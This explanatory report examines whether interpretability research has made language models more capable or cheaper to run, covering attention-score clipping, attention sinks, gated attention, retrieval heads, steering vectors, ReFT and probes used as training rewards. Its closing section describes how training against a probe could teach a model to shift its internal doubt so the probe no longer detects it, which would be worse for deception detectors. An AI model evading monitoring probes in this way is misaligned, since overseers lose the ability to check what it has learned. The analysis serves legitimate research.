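The report doesn't include a trillion-parameter run without clipping. Its controlled test used models with 3 billion parameters and a stricter threshold of 30, and showed that clipping did almost no harm to the loss. The evidence that clipping prevented spikes in Kimi K2 is therefore indirect, though the growth in the trial model makes it fairly convincing. Muon changes a weight matrix by equal amounts in many directions, while Adam concentrates on a few. Moonshot's researchers hypothesize that this difference causes the growth by making an update more likely to strengthen a direction in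 which the matrix is already large.

In its announcement of the model, Kimi described clipping as a general technique that might have other uses in stabilising training. A year later, *DriveZero* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, used clipping with a threshold of 1,000 and avoided the loss spikes that appeared without it. Clipping also reduced the rounding errors from running the finished model with 16-bit numbers, which chips process faster than 32-bit ones. Very large scores make these errors worse. Using clipping instead of normalisation lowered the largest score from 5,125 to 995 and the average error from switching to 16 bits from 0.032 to 0.004.

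Clipping does not keep training stable at very high learning rates. In *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025), it did about as well as normalisation at the lowest rate tested, but training became unstable at high rates. In *Musec* (2026), a small language model diverged at the highest rate with or without clipping, but remained stable with a method that limits the optimiser's updates.

### How much warning internal measurements give

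Nobody has established how high an attention score must be before it indicates unstable training. Moonshot clipped scores at 100 and the driving team at 1,000, while the runs that diverged for Wortsman and colleagues had passed 10,000. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a widely used model, has a largest score of about 4,800 and more than two dozen heads above 100. These heads attend to attention sinks, and their scores barely grew when the researchers trained the model further. Rising scores are probably a better warning than high ones, although NVIDIA's team thinks that scores may also rise in healthy runs, because some heads benefit from concentrating on a few relevant rows of a table.

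Loss spikes are harder to predict. Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence, not fast spikes, and the Abu Dhabi team found no useful early warning in the size of the gradient. In the 375-billion-parameter model, an unusually large gradient roughly doubled the odds of a spike within the next ten steps, but that gradient may already have been part of the spike. Large gradients did not help predict spikes 11 to 100 steps ahead.

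The team's automatic monitor reads only the training loss. Every 30 minutes it checks the last 35 minutes of the run, and if ten consecutive steps have a loss above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2, it restarts the run from a checkpoint saved before the spike. The team deliberately lets it restart from the same checkpoint repeatedly, so that an engineer who sees the run keep failing at one step knows to go back further.

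The model had 154 spikes in the training that led to its final version, and another 222 in stretches that the team discarded. These counts aren't comparable with Moonshot's zero, because Moonshot's researchers judged from a plot of the loss, while the Abu Dhabi team counted every time the loss jumped above its recent level by more than five times its typical fluctuation. Half of the spikes they counted in the first phase lasted four steps or fewer. The two models also differed in optimiser and learning rate schedule, so the comparison is little evidence of whether clipping would have helped in Abu Dhabi.

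The Abu Dhabi team did try to prevent instability through the design of some of its models. Ordinary normalisation of the activations lets a single value grow as large as the square root of the model's width, which is about 90 at a width of 8,192. Four of the six models normalise the activations in smaller groups, which lowers this limit. *K2-Horizon* reports that the change made training substantially more stable, but in the finished runs the 7-billion-parameter model still needed 43 rewinds with the groups, while the smallest model needed three without them.

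### Interpretability or ordinary engineering?

Most of this work is interpretability under Potts's broad reading of the term. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he also argues that people define the field too narrowly when they say that interpretability is analysis by definition and ends once someone uses the analysis to improve a model.

The case for calling this work engineering is that the quantities are simple. A maximum score or the length of a vector has no human-readable meaning. Djolonga and colleagues didn't need to know which token each head focused on or what the head was for, and Moonshot's software treats a head that tracks grammar exactly like one that copies names. An engineer can use these numbers without a theory of what the network has learned.

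The diagnosis seems to count as interpretability. That a head copies from only one token is a fact about how the network computes its output, and it explained why training failed, so it is slightly more of an interpretability result than μP. The size of the gradient and the constant in Adam don't count as interpretability, and neither does the gradient noise scale. The remedy, QK-Clip, doesn't count either, because it is an engineering rule based on the diagnosis.

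As with Chinchilla and μP, the gains were intended, so they are not spillover, but they show how quickly a useful measurement can spread when it is made during training. Using a finding about circuits means designing a component and training a model around it. A developer who wants to watch attention scores already computes them, can add the correction in a few lines, and finds out in the next run whether it works. Moonshot had already released a trillion-parameter model trained with its clipping by the time outsiders could read about the method. Google's image team reported in February 2023 that it used a normalisation from Justin Gilmer, one of its members, whose paper on the method was still unpublished seven months later.

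## Which findings about model internals have made models cheaper to run?

Two findings about attention heads have made it cheaper for models to process long texts. Most heads put much of their weight on the first token, whatever it is, and only a minority need to attend to tokens far back in the text. Engineers have used both findings to discard stored data the model doesn't need. Methods that didn't come from studying model internals have saved at least as much.

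### The memory that grows with every token

To generate a token, every attention head needs the keys and values of all the tokens so far. Computing them again each time would waste work, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. The cache takes up

$$M = 2 \times L \times H \times d \times T \times b$$

bytes, where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of key-value heads per layer, $d$ the length of each key, $T$ the number of tokens and $b$ the bytes per number. The 2 is there because every key comes with a value.

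Meta's open model Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each. For every token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers, at 2 bytes per number. Each token thus adds $2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072$ bytes to the key-value cache, and a million tokens ($2^{20}$) take 137 gigabytes. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) give the same figure in *DuoAttention* and point out that a graphics chip with 80 gigabytes cannot hold it. The model's weights need only about 16 gigabytes. The chip also has to read the whole cache for every new token, so generation slows down as the text grows.

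### Attention sinks and StreamingLLM

Keeping only the most recent tokens limits the size of the cache but makes the model's predictions much worse. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book. Its perplexity was 5,158 when they kept the last 1,024 tokens in the cache, and 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens and the last 1,020.

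"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" found that the model needed tokens in the first four positions, but that their content hardly mattered. When line breaks replaced the original four tokens, perplexity was still only 5.60. Attention maps of a smaller Llama-2 model showed that, after the first two layers, heads put most of their weight on the first token. The paper calls such tokens attention sinks and attributes them to softmax, which makes attention weights add up to one. The first token is a convenient place for the spare weight because every later token can attend to it.

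Deleting the sink does so much damage because softmax then gives its weight to the remaining tokens. Suppose a head gives the sink a score of 6 and three ordinary tokens a score of 1 each. After softmax, the sink gets 98 percent of the weight and the other three share 2 percent, so the head adds almost nothing. If the software deletes the sink, the three tokens share 100 percent, and the head adds their values at about fifty times the strength.

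The team's method, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens and a sliding window of recent ones. It numbers the tokens by their place in the cache, so the gap between the two groups doesn't grow with the text. The method needs no further training. With it, Llama-2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia models ran on 4 million tokens with stable perplexity. StreamingLLM was up to 22.2 times as fast per token as recomputing the whole window each time, the only other method that preserved quality. Without the first tokens, which act as attention sinks, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B but only from 12.1 to 17.9 in Falcon-7B.

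A model running StreamingLLM cannot recall anything the software has deleted, so the method doesn't give it a longer memory. In StreamingLLM's question-answering test, each answer was 20 lines back. The method therefore suits a chatbot that runs all day and mostly needs the last few minutes of conversation.

According to the paper, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Hugging Face's Transformers library and other serving software have adopted StreamingLLM. The team set out to make models faster, so the gain isn't spillover, but it came from studying what the heads were doing. Somebody else would probably have found the trick soon, as *DuoAttention* also credits a separate 2023 paper by Chi Han and colleagues for the pattern of attending only to the first and most recent tokens.

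### Massive activations and low precision

Tokens that act as sinks often have a few extremely large activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found at most four among the about 40,000 activations at a layer of LLaMA2-7B. The largest was 2,622, and the median activation was 0.2. The large activations were always in the same two places in a token's list of numbers, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

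When Sun and colleagues set these four massive activations to zero, the model's average accuracy on a group of tests fell from 69 to 37 percent. Setting them to their average values instead didn't change accuracy. The activations therefore carry no information about the text, but the model relies on them as constants. Attention heads attend strongly to the tokens that hold them, and those tokens add nearly the same values to every other token's activations. The team then trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra key and value in each head to serve as the constant, and it performed as well as the ordinary version without developing massive activations.

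These outliers make a model harder to run in low precision. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory they need, but an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. If the software spaces those values evenly over a range that includes 2,622, they are about 20 apart, and any activation smaller than about 10 in magnitude becomes zero. In LLaMA2-7B, that would erase all but about a hundred of the 40,000 activations. Engineers can avoid this by handling the outliers separately, but that complicates the software. Sun and colleagues presented their finding as useful for research on compressing models.

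### Registers in image models

Some transformers that process images have the same problem. They treat each patch of a picture as a token, and a few patches develop very large activations and attract attention that has little to do with their content. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) proposed adding a few blank tokens, called registers, for the network to use instead. Four registers add less than 2 percent to the computation and make attention maps much cleaner. Models with registers also did better on later tasks than models without them.

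The original explanation was that registers collect information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing every register's activations with their averages over 10,000 images. The largest model still classified 87.0 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, so its registers were also acting as constants. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that a single token can reproduce most of the effect of four registers, which supports this view. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated design for image transformers, includes four registers by default.

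Register tokens, which Potts lists among the improvements that interpretability has produced, do improve a model's quality. But they don't make it cheaper to run, because the network has slightly more tokens to process.

### Why sinks form

By 2026 researchers had worked out much of how attention sinks form in ordinary language models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the process through the layers. A few early feed-forward blocks greatly amplify any token whose activations point in a particular direction, and the huge values persist because later layers only add to the running total. Normalisation then shrinks the token's other activations almost to nothing, so very different tokens end up with nearly identical keys. Heads whose queries match that key use all these tokens as sinks.

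Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single number in the input to one of these blocks controls whether the amplification happens, and that the number's position is fixed in any given model. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, the first token's activations grow sharply at the same layer where heads begin to attend to it.

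However, models can form sinks in more than one way. The conference version of the *Spike* paper, *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, reports that massive activations and sinks no longer occur together when normalisation doesn't precede each block. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies a circuit for sinks in GPT-2-style models, but some models have sinks without one or another of its components.

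Research on what sinks do is more useful to engineers. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes a sink as a way to scale down a head's output, much as in the calculation above, because a high score for the sink shrinks everything else the head would have added. This explains why simply removing the normalisation steps gets rid of the outliers but harms performance or stability. The network still needs a way to scale down its heads, and it performs as well or better if the designer supplies one.

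### Gated attention

Alibaba's Qwen team had already tested such a control. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the output $Y$ of each attention head by a gate that depends on the current token's activations $X$:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W_\theta),$$

where, as in Engram's gate, $\sigma$ keeps each number between 0 and 1 and training sets the matrix $W_\theta$. A head with nothing to add can close its gate, so it doesn't need a sink.

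The team compared more than 30 variants. The table shows four versions of a model after training on 400 billion tokens. The model has 15 billion parameters, and each token uses about 2.5 billion of them. The activation column gives the largest activation, averaged over the layers.

| Version | Attention on first token (%) | Largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7 | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.8 |
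| Gate on each head's output | 4.8 | 94 | 5.761 | 60.8 |
| Gate on the values instead | 29.7 | 125 | 5.820 | 59.2 |
| Output gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1 | 892 | 5.900 | 60.1 |

The gate on the values nearly removed the massive activations but left a strong sink, so sinks can exist without massive activations. The last version kept almost the whole sink and still got nearly half of the improvement in perplexity, so removing the sink accounts for only part of the gain. Qiu and colleagues attribute that version's improvement to the extra flexibility of a non-linear step between two matrices.

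The gate's clearest benefit for anyone running a model is on long texts. The team trained two smaller models, one with the gate and one without, on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. They then extended the limit to 128,000 by adjusting how the models encode position, with no further training. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark and the ordinary one scored 31.7. Before the extension, their scores at 32,000 tokens were almost equal (79.8 and 79.5). A developer who uses the gate can therefore skip some expensive training on long texts. The gate also kept training stable at a learning rate that made the ordinary model diverge, and it added less than 2 percent to the running time.

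Interpretability deserves less credit for the gate than the result suggests. Gates have been common in neural networks since the 1990s, and the Qwen team set out to learn what they do in attention. The team guessed that gates might remove sinks only after seeing that they were mostly closed. Interpretability's link to the gate is more direct in a 2023 paper by Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues, who gated attention in older language and image models because outliers made the models hard to run in low precision. The gates let a head skip its update without creating outliers.

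Widely used models now include the gate. The published version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* reports that Qwen3-Next uses it. Alibaba Cloud says this is partly because the gate removes sinks and massive activations, which keeps the arithmetic stable. According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), the Qwen models from 3.5 through 3.8 combine gated attention with Gated DeltaNet, a layer that needs less computation. In the largest version of Qwen3.5 described in Raschka's *gated attention*, 15 of the 60 layers use attention.

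### Retrieval heads

StreamingLLM fails when the answer to a question is in the deleted part of the text. To find the heads that fetch answers from earlier text, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only the sentence answers. For each token of the answer, they checked whether a head gave its largest attention weight to that same token in the hidden sentence as the model wrote it. A head's score was the fraction of tokens for which it did, so nine out of ten gave a score of 0.9.

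The team averaged about 600 such tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if it scored above 0.1. Only about 3 to 6 percent of heads qualified in every model they studied, and further training left the set almost unchanged. When the team disabled the top 50, about 5 percent of all heads, every model found the hidden sentence less than half the time. Disabling random heads had much less effect. The models still wrote fluently, but when asked about the best thing to do in San Francisco, one recommended the beach instead of the answer in the text, eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. When a model made up an answer like this, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, the sink.

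Once engineers know which attention heads need the full cache, they can keep a short one for the rest. *DuoAttention* gives a method for finding those heads.

1. It gives each key-value head a dial $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which starts at 1. The head's output is $\alpha$ times its normal output plus $1-\alpha$ times what it would produce if it could see only the first and most recent tokens.
2. It adjusts the dials and nothing else, on long texts that contain ten hidden passkeys. The procedure penalises changes to the model's activations at the passkeys and also penalises high dials.
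3. Heads whose dials stay above a threshold keep the full cache. The others store only the first and most recent tokens.

*DuoAttention* keeps the full key-value cache for only some attention heads, and choosing those heads takes a few hours on eight chips. In Llama-2-7B, a quarter of the heads kept the full cache, which cut memory use by a factor of up to 2.55 and made generation up to 2.18 times as fast. In Llama-3-8B, half the key-value heads kept it, and the corresponding figures were 1.67 and 1.50. Accuracy on long documents was about the same as with the full cache on most tasks. On a coding test, Llama-3-70B scored 47.1 percent with half the cache, compared with 47.9 percent with the full cache and 5.6 percent with StreamingLLM using the same amount of memory as *DuoAttention*.

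*DuoAttention* keeps far more heads than Wu's 5 percent. Xiao, Tang and colleagues define a retrieval head by how much the output changes when the head loses its older tokens, which worked much better in their tests than picking heads by their attention weights. The earlier explanation suggested that such heads existed, but the team needed its own test to find the ones that matter for saving memory.

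This is the closest case to spillover in efficiency work. Wu and colleagues mainly wanted to explain how models find facts, though they suggested that their results could help compress the cache. They got the idea of looking for retrieval heads partly from research on induction heads. Guangxuan Xiao, who led the StreamingLLM work, co-authored both later papers, so some of the influence probably came through him. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) instead tries to improve performance on long texts by optimising the retrieval heads.

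### Skipping layers

A model can also save computation by using fewer layers. The logit lens, which was used in designing Engram, shows what a model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. The prediction at a middle layer often matches the token the model finally picks. With early exit, the software checks the prediction partway through and stops if it looks confident enough. If 60 percent of tokens could leave a 40-layer model after layer 20, the average token would use 28 layers, or 30 percent fewer.

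Stopping at a middle layer sometimes produces the wrong token even when that layer's prediction has high confidence. It also leaves the token without keys and values in the later layers, where other tokens may need them. Some designs solve both problems by using the early layers only to draft several tokens, which the full model then checks in one pass. Drafted tokens are kept only if they match the full model's predictions, so no accuracy is lost, but the saving is smaller because the later layers still run.

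Layer removal deletes the same layers for every token. Researchers choose them by comparing the activations that enter and leave each layer, and in many open models some of the deeper layers barely change the activations. Deleting a block of these layers tends to reduce accuracy only slightly on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, until so many are removed that accuracy falls steeply. Arithmetic and long written answers usually get worse after fewer deletions. As in the sandwich example, a model can lose an important ability and still write fluently.

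Newer designs may have fewer layers to spare. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models by reinforcement learning, removing all the linear-attention layers from Qwen3.5 multiplied its perplexity by more than 35,000, and removing all the ordinary attention layers multiplied it by about 82. The model depends heavily on both kinds, though nobody would remove all the layers of one kind to save money.

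### Savings from other methods

Other methods of shrinking the cache are at least as effective. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama-2-7B has 32 key-value heads per layer and Llama-3-8B has 8, which alone makes the cache four times smaller. Storing the cache in 4 bits instead of 16 also makes it four times smaller. Qwen3.5 uses linear attention in three of every four layers, and the memory those layers need doesn't grow with the length of the text.

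| Method | Share of the full cache on long texts | Needs a newly trained model? | Came from looking inside a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | fixed size, but forgets old text | no | yes |
| *DuoAttention* on Llama-2-7B | about 25% | no | yes |
| *DuoAttention* on Llama-3-8B | about 50% | no | yes |
| Grouped-query attention (8 heads, not 32) | 25% | yes | no |
| 4-bit cache | 25% | no | no |
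| Linear attention in three of four layers | about 25% | yes | not clearly |

Alibaba made larger gains by redesigning the whole model. *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs* reports that Qwen3-Next generates text more than ten times as fast on texts of more than 32,000 tokens. The speedup comes from both linear attention and a mixture of experts that uses only 3 billion of the model's 80 billion parameters for each token, so how much each contributes is unclear.

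The methods can be combined. With *DuoAttention*, 8-bit weights and a 4-bit cache, Llama-3-8B could process 3.3 million tokens on one 80-gigabyte chip, 6.4 times as many as with the full 16-bit cache. Halving the number of heads that keep a full cache can account for a factor of about two, and lower precision for a factor of about three. But one method can also reduce the savings from another. When several queries share a key-value head, the head has to keep its full cache if any of them needs old tokens, which is probably why *DuoAttention* saved less on Llama-3-8B than on Llama-2-7B. In a model like Qwen3.5, *DuoAttention* could shorten the cache in only a quarter of the layers.

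## Does reading and steering a model's representations make it more capable?

Probes and steering vectors can raise a model's benchmark scores, but they seem mostly to bring out abilities the model already had, and ordinary prompting often works as well. The evidence for capability gains is stronger when researchers train small edits to a model's activations, or use probes to grade its answers during training.

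### How to build a probe and a steering vector

To train a probe for truthfulness, a researcher collects answers that people have labelled true or false, runs the model on each, and saves the activations $x$ at a chosen place in the network. The probe computes

$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot x + b),$$

where $\theta \cdot x$ multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the products. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for true answers and close to 0 for false ones. The model's own weights stay the same. The researcher then tests the probe on answers that she held back, because a probe with thousands of adjustable numbers can memorise its examples.

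To build a steering vector, she can average the activations $h$ for each group of answers and subtract one average from the other. While the model runs, the software adds the result to the activations at the chosen layer:

$$v = \mathrm{mean}(h_{\text{true}}) - \mathrm{mean}(h_{\text{false}}), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. Suppose a layer had only three activations per token. For two true answers they were (2, 0, 1) and (4, 2, 1), and for two false ones they were (1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1). The averages are (3, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), so $v$ is (2, −1, 0). If a new token has activations (1, 2, 5), steering with $\alpha = 1$ changes them to (3, 1, 5). The third number stays the same because its average was the same in both groups.

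The same vector can also read activations. Its dot product with them is 4 and 6 for the true answers, and 1 and −1 for the false ones. For the new token, steering raises the dot product from 0 to 5. With $\alpha = 20$, the activations would be (41, −18, 5), which is far from anything the later layers received during training. A model steered this hard usually produces text that doesn't make sense.

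### Inference-Time Intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used both techniques to make language models more truthful. For every attention head in LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, they trained a probe to separate true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about which many people have false beliefs. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3 percent of the time on answers it had not seen. The model's own answers were about 40 percentage points less accurate than the probe. They took this as a sign that the model contains information about truth that doesn't reach its output. The gap may overstate how much, since a probe that guesses between true and false is right half the time.

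Their method steers only the heads that seem to matter.

1. It ranks the heads by the accuracy of their probes and keeps the best 48, about 5 percent of the total.
2. For each of these heads, it finds the direction from the average activations for false answers to the average for true ones, and measures how much the activations normally vary along it.
3. As the model writes, it shifts the head's output in that direction by 15 times this normal variation.

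The shift is the same for every text, so a developer can build it into the model's constants, where it adds almost no computation when the model runs. The table shows results for LLaMA-7B when each method was allowed to use 5 percent of the TruthfulQA questions. The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by always answering "I have no comment".

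| Method | True and informative (%) | True (%) | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 30.5 | 31.6 | 2.16 |
| Further training on the questions | 36.1 | 47.1 | 2.10 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 43.5 | 49.1 | 2.48 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | – |
| Worked examples and intervention | 51.4 | 53.5 | – |

The gain was larger on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, whose main score doubled from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. But steering made LLaMA-7B clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Its loss rose from 2.16 to 2.48, which corresponds to an increase in perplexity from about 8.7 to 11.9. In Vicuna, another LLaMA descendant, perplexity roughly doubled. Stronger steering also made LLaMA-7B more likely to decline to comment.

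Li and colleagues then used the same directions on tests unrelated to common misconceptions. LLaMA-7B's score rose from 35.7 to 40.2 percent on MMLU, by 4.7 points on real search queries, and by 1.5 points on trivia. The researchers were trying to make the model's answers more honest, so the gain in general knowledge scores is a case of capability spillover in a controlled test. They think MMLU scores rose probably because its questions and answers are similar to TruthfulQA's. The model was also weak to begin with, since guessing among MMLU's four options gives 25 percent.

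The TruthfulQA result would look like a capability gain even without these extra tests. TruthfulQA scores rise with general capability, as Ren and colleagues found, probably because avoiding a misconception is nearly the same as knowing the right answer. But a developer who only wanted a higher score could have put worked examples in the prompt, which raised LLaMA-7B's score more than the intervention did.

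### Training the edit

Developers often fine-tune a trained model, which means training it further to do a particular task well. To save memory, many use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each large weight matrix fixed and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 update requires learning 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

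*ReFT* (2024) proposes training an edit to the activations instead. The idea comes directly from an interpretability experiment. Suppose a researcher thinks that a model records whether a subject is plural in one small part of its activations. She runs the model on "The key" and on "The keys", copies that part from the second run into the first, and checks whether "are" becomes likelier than "is". If $s$ is the activations from the second run and the $r$ rows of the matrix $R$ pick out the part to copy, the swap is $h + R^\top(Rs - Rh)$. The ReFT researchers replaced the copied values with learned ones:

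$$h \leftarrow h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh).$$

$Rh$ is a set of $r$ numbers read from the activations, $Wh + b$ is what they should be for the task, and the formula replaces the first with the second. A steering vector adds the same thing every time, while this edit depends on the activations. With $r = 8$ and 4,096 activations per token, it has 65,544 numbers to learn, almost the same as LoRA for one matrix. ReFT needs fewer parameters than LoRA because one such edit per layer is often enough, while developers usually apply LoRA to several matrices in every layer, often at a higher rank.

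The table compares LoRA with LoReFT, the main version of the method. Parameter counts are a percentage of the model's own.

| Task | Model | LoRA parameters | LoRA score | LoReFT parameters | LoReFT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | LLaMA-7B | 0.826% | 74.7 | 0.031% | 80.2 |
| Commonsense questions | Llama-3 8B | 0.700% | 80.8 | 0.026% | 86.6 |
| Arithmetic problems | LLaMA-7B | 0.826% | 46.9 | 0.031% | 42.6 |
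| Arithmetic problems | LLaMA-13B | 0.670% | 51.1 | 0.025% | 49.6 |
| Following instructions | Llama-2 7B | 0.125% | 81.5 | 0.004% | 85.6 |

ReFT was better at commonsense questions and at following instructions, with roughly 27 to 32 times fewer parameters. Its lead over the best alternative was smaller than the table suggests, because DoRA, a refinement of LoRA, scored 85.2 on the commonsense questions with Llama-3. The LoRA scores come from other teams' papers. This could favour ReFT, because its team did not retune LoRA, or it could favour LoRA, because the ReFT team says many such papers choose their settings on the test questions.

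The arithmetic results are a reason for caution about using ReFT on current models. The method edits only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and its inventors suspect that the effect fades as the answer gets longer. Many systems now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so a method that works best on short answers is less useful than it was in 2024.

ReFT was designed to improve models, so its gains were not a side effect. Potts, one of the paper's authors, wants interpretability to contribute directly to better models, and the paper presents ReFT as a way around the field's usual difficulty in doing so. Its debt to interpretability is still unusually clear, because the team took the method's formula from that research, whereas the engineers who built H3 took a test from circuit research.

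### AxBench

Most steering methods did badly when researchers began comparing them with the obvious alternatives. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), from the same Stanford group, tested the methods on 500 concepts in two of Google's open Gemma-2 models. In one test, each method had to detect whether a text contained a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the other, it had to make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated request.

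For steering, a language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it incorporated the concept, how relevant it was to the request and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer with grades of 2, 1 and 2 scores $3/(1/2 + 1 + 1/2) = 1.5$. If any grade is zero, so is the overall score, as when an answer mentions the concept but ignores the request. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

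| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For steering, prompting means putting a short instruction to include the concept before the request. For detection, it means asking a language model whether the concept is present. Counting words was nearly as good at detection (0.914) and much better than the sparse autoencoder. Probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so a direction that reveals a concept may be a poor one to steer with. Li and colleagues had also found that steering LLaMA along the probe's direction worked less well than using the difference between averages.

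### Steering methods since AxBench

Part of the trouble with sparse autoencoders was choosing which features to use. The *AxBench* team took its feature labels from an automatic labelling system and acknowledged that they were often shallow. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) selects features by their effect on the model's output, which nearly tripled the steering score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags that people give their posts on question-and-answer sites, and the steering came close to LoRA's level but still fell short of prompting. Their method keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so it tests sparse autoencoders on concepts they represent well, which is easier than testing them on 500 concepts chosen beforehand. They describe steering with these features as "*controlled* damage"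 to the model and don't expect it to be very useful in products.

Trained steering vectors have come closer to prompting. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, narrowed the gap substantially on Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters. Their method was also better at making a model avoid a concept when users wrote jailbreaks that defeated an instruction in the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, studied what prompting does to activations and found that it changes them a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. They trained a version that computes a separate strength for each token:

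$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\, z,$$

where $z$ is the steering vector and $w$ and $b$ are learned. Its best versions compared well with prompting on AxBench. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports another new method that beats prompting on TruthfulQA and on tests of personality and emotion in all three models it covers, although prompting stays ahead on AxBench.

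Side effects make these successes look weaker. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models and also tested the steered models' knowledge, mathematics, fluency and safety. Any activation steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also did more harm on these other measures. For example, Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 in the larger model, but the other measures fell by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. Stronger steering generally did more harm.

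A developer may want to steer a model's style or subject, but doing so usually makes the model slightly less capable. Prompting also takes no development work. Steering has an advantage when a prompt is easy to override, or when a developer wants to adjust the strength of the effect continuously.

### Probes as rewards

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. For open-ended tasks such as writing an accurate biography, developers often pay for a large model to search the web and grade each claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability research company, tried replacing most of that grading with probes. They aimed to reduce hallucinations, or made-up statements, in Google's Gemma-3-12B.

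1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web access, labelled the claims in Gemma's long answers as supported or not. The team used the labels to train two probes, one to find claims in a text and one to estimate whether each was made up.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the software asks Gemma in a separate context whether to keep it, retract it or correct it.
3. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's labels, score the response. One grades retractions and the other grades corrections.
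4. The software multiplies this score by ratings for legibility and relevance, and reinforcement learning shifts Gemma's weights towards responses with high rewards.

The complete system fabricated 58 percent fewer claims than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from training Gemma to make fewer false claims, and 13 came from fixing or withdrawing flagged claims. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which seems to have made the rest of the answer more careful. Much of the benefit did not require reinforcement learning, since adding the same monitoring probes and inserted corrections to the original model cut hallucinations by around 31 percent.

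The trained model was not generally more capable. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2 percent, and its score on grade-school mathematics rose from 72.3 to 73.0. Its answers contained as many claims as before, so making fewer claims does not explain the result. One weakness in the evidence is that Gemini provided both the training labels and the final grades, so any systematic error in its judgement would affect both. The team audited the labels by hand for such errors.

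The method's low cost may matter more than the hallucination result. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. If probes can grade other open-ended work this cheaply, developers could use reinforcement learning on many tasks where it is now too expensive. Prasad and colleagues suggest using the method to make code or reasoning shorter without losing performance, which would make models cheaper to run. Such uses would improve capabilities much more than any steering vector has, but the evidence so far comes from one task and one mid-sized model.

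### Learning to evade the probe

Training against a probe could ruin the probe. Suppose a model's activations record doubt about a fact along one direction, a probe reads that direction, and training penalises the model whenever the probe detects doubt behind a confident claim. The penalty falls if the model stops making things up, but it also falls if the weights change so that the doubt appears along another direction that the probe doesn't read. The penalty doesn't favour the first outcome over the second, and afterwards the developer can't use the probe to check which one the model has learned. Losing the probe would be even worse if it was meant to detect deception.

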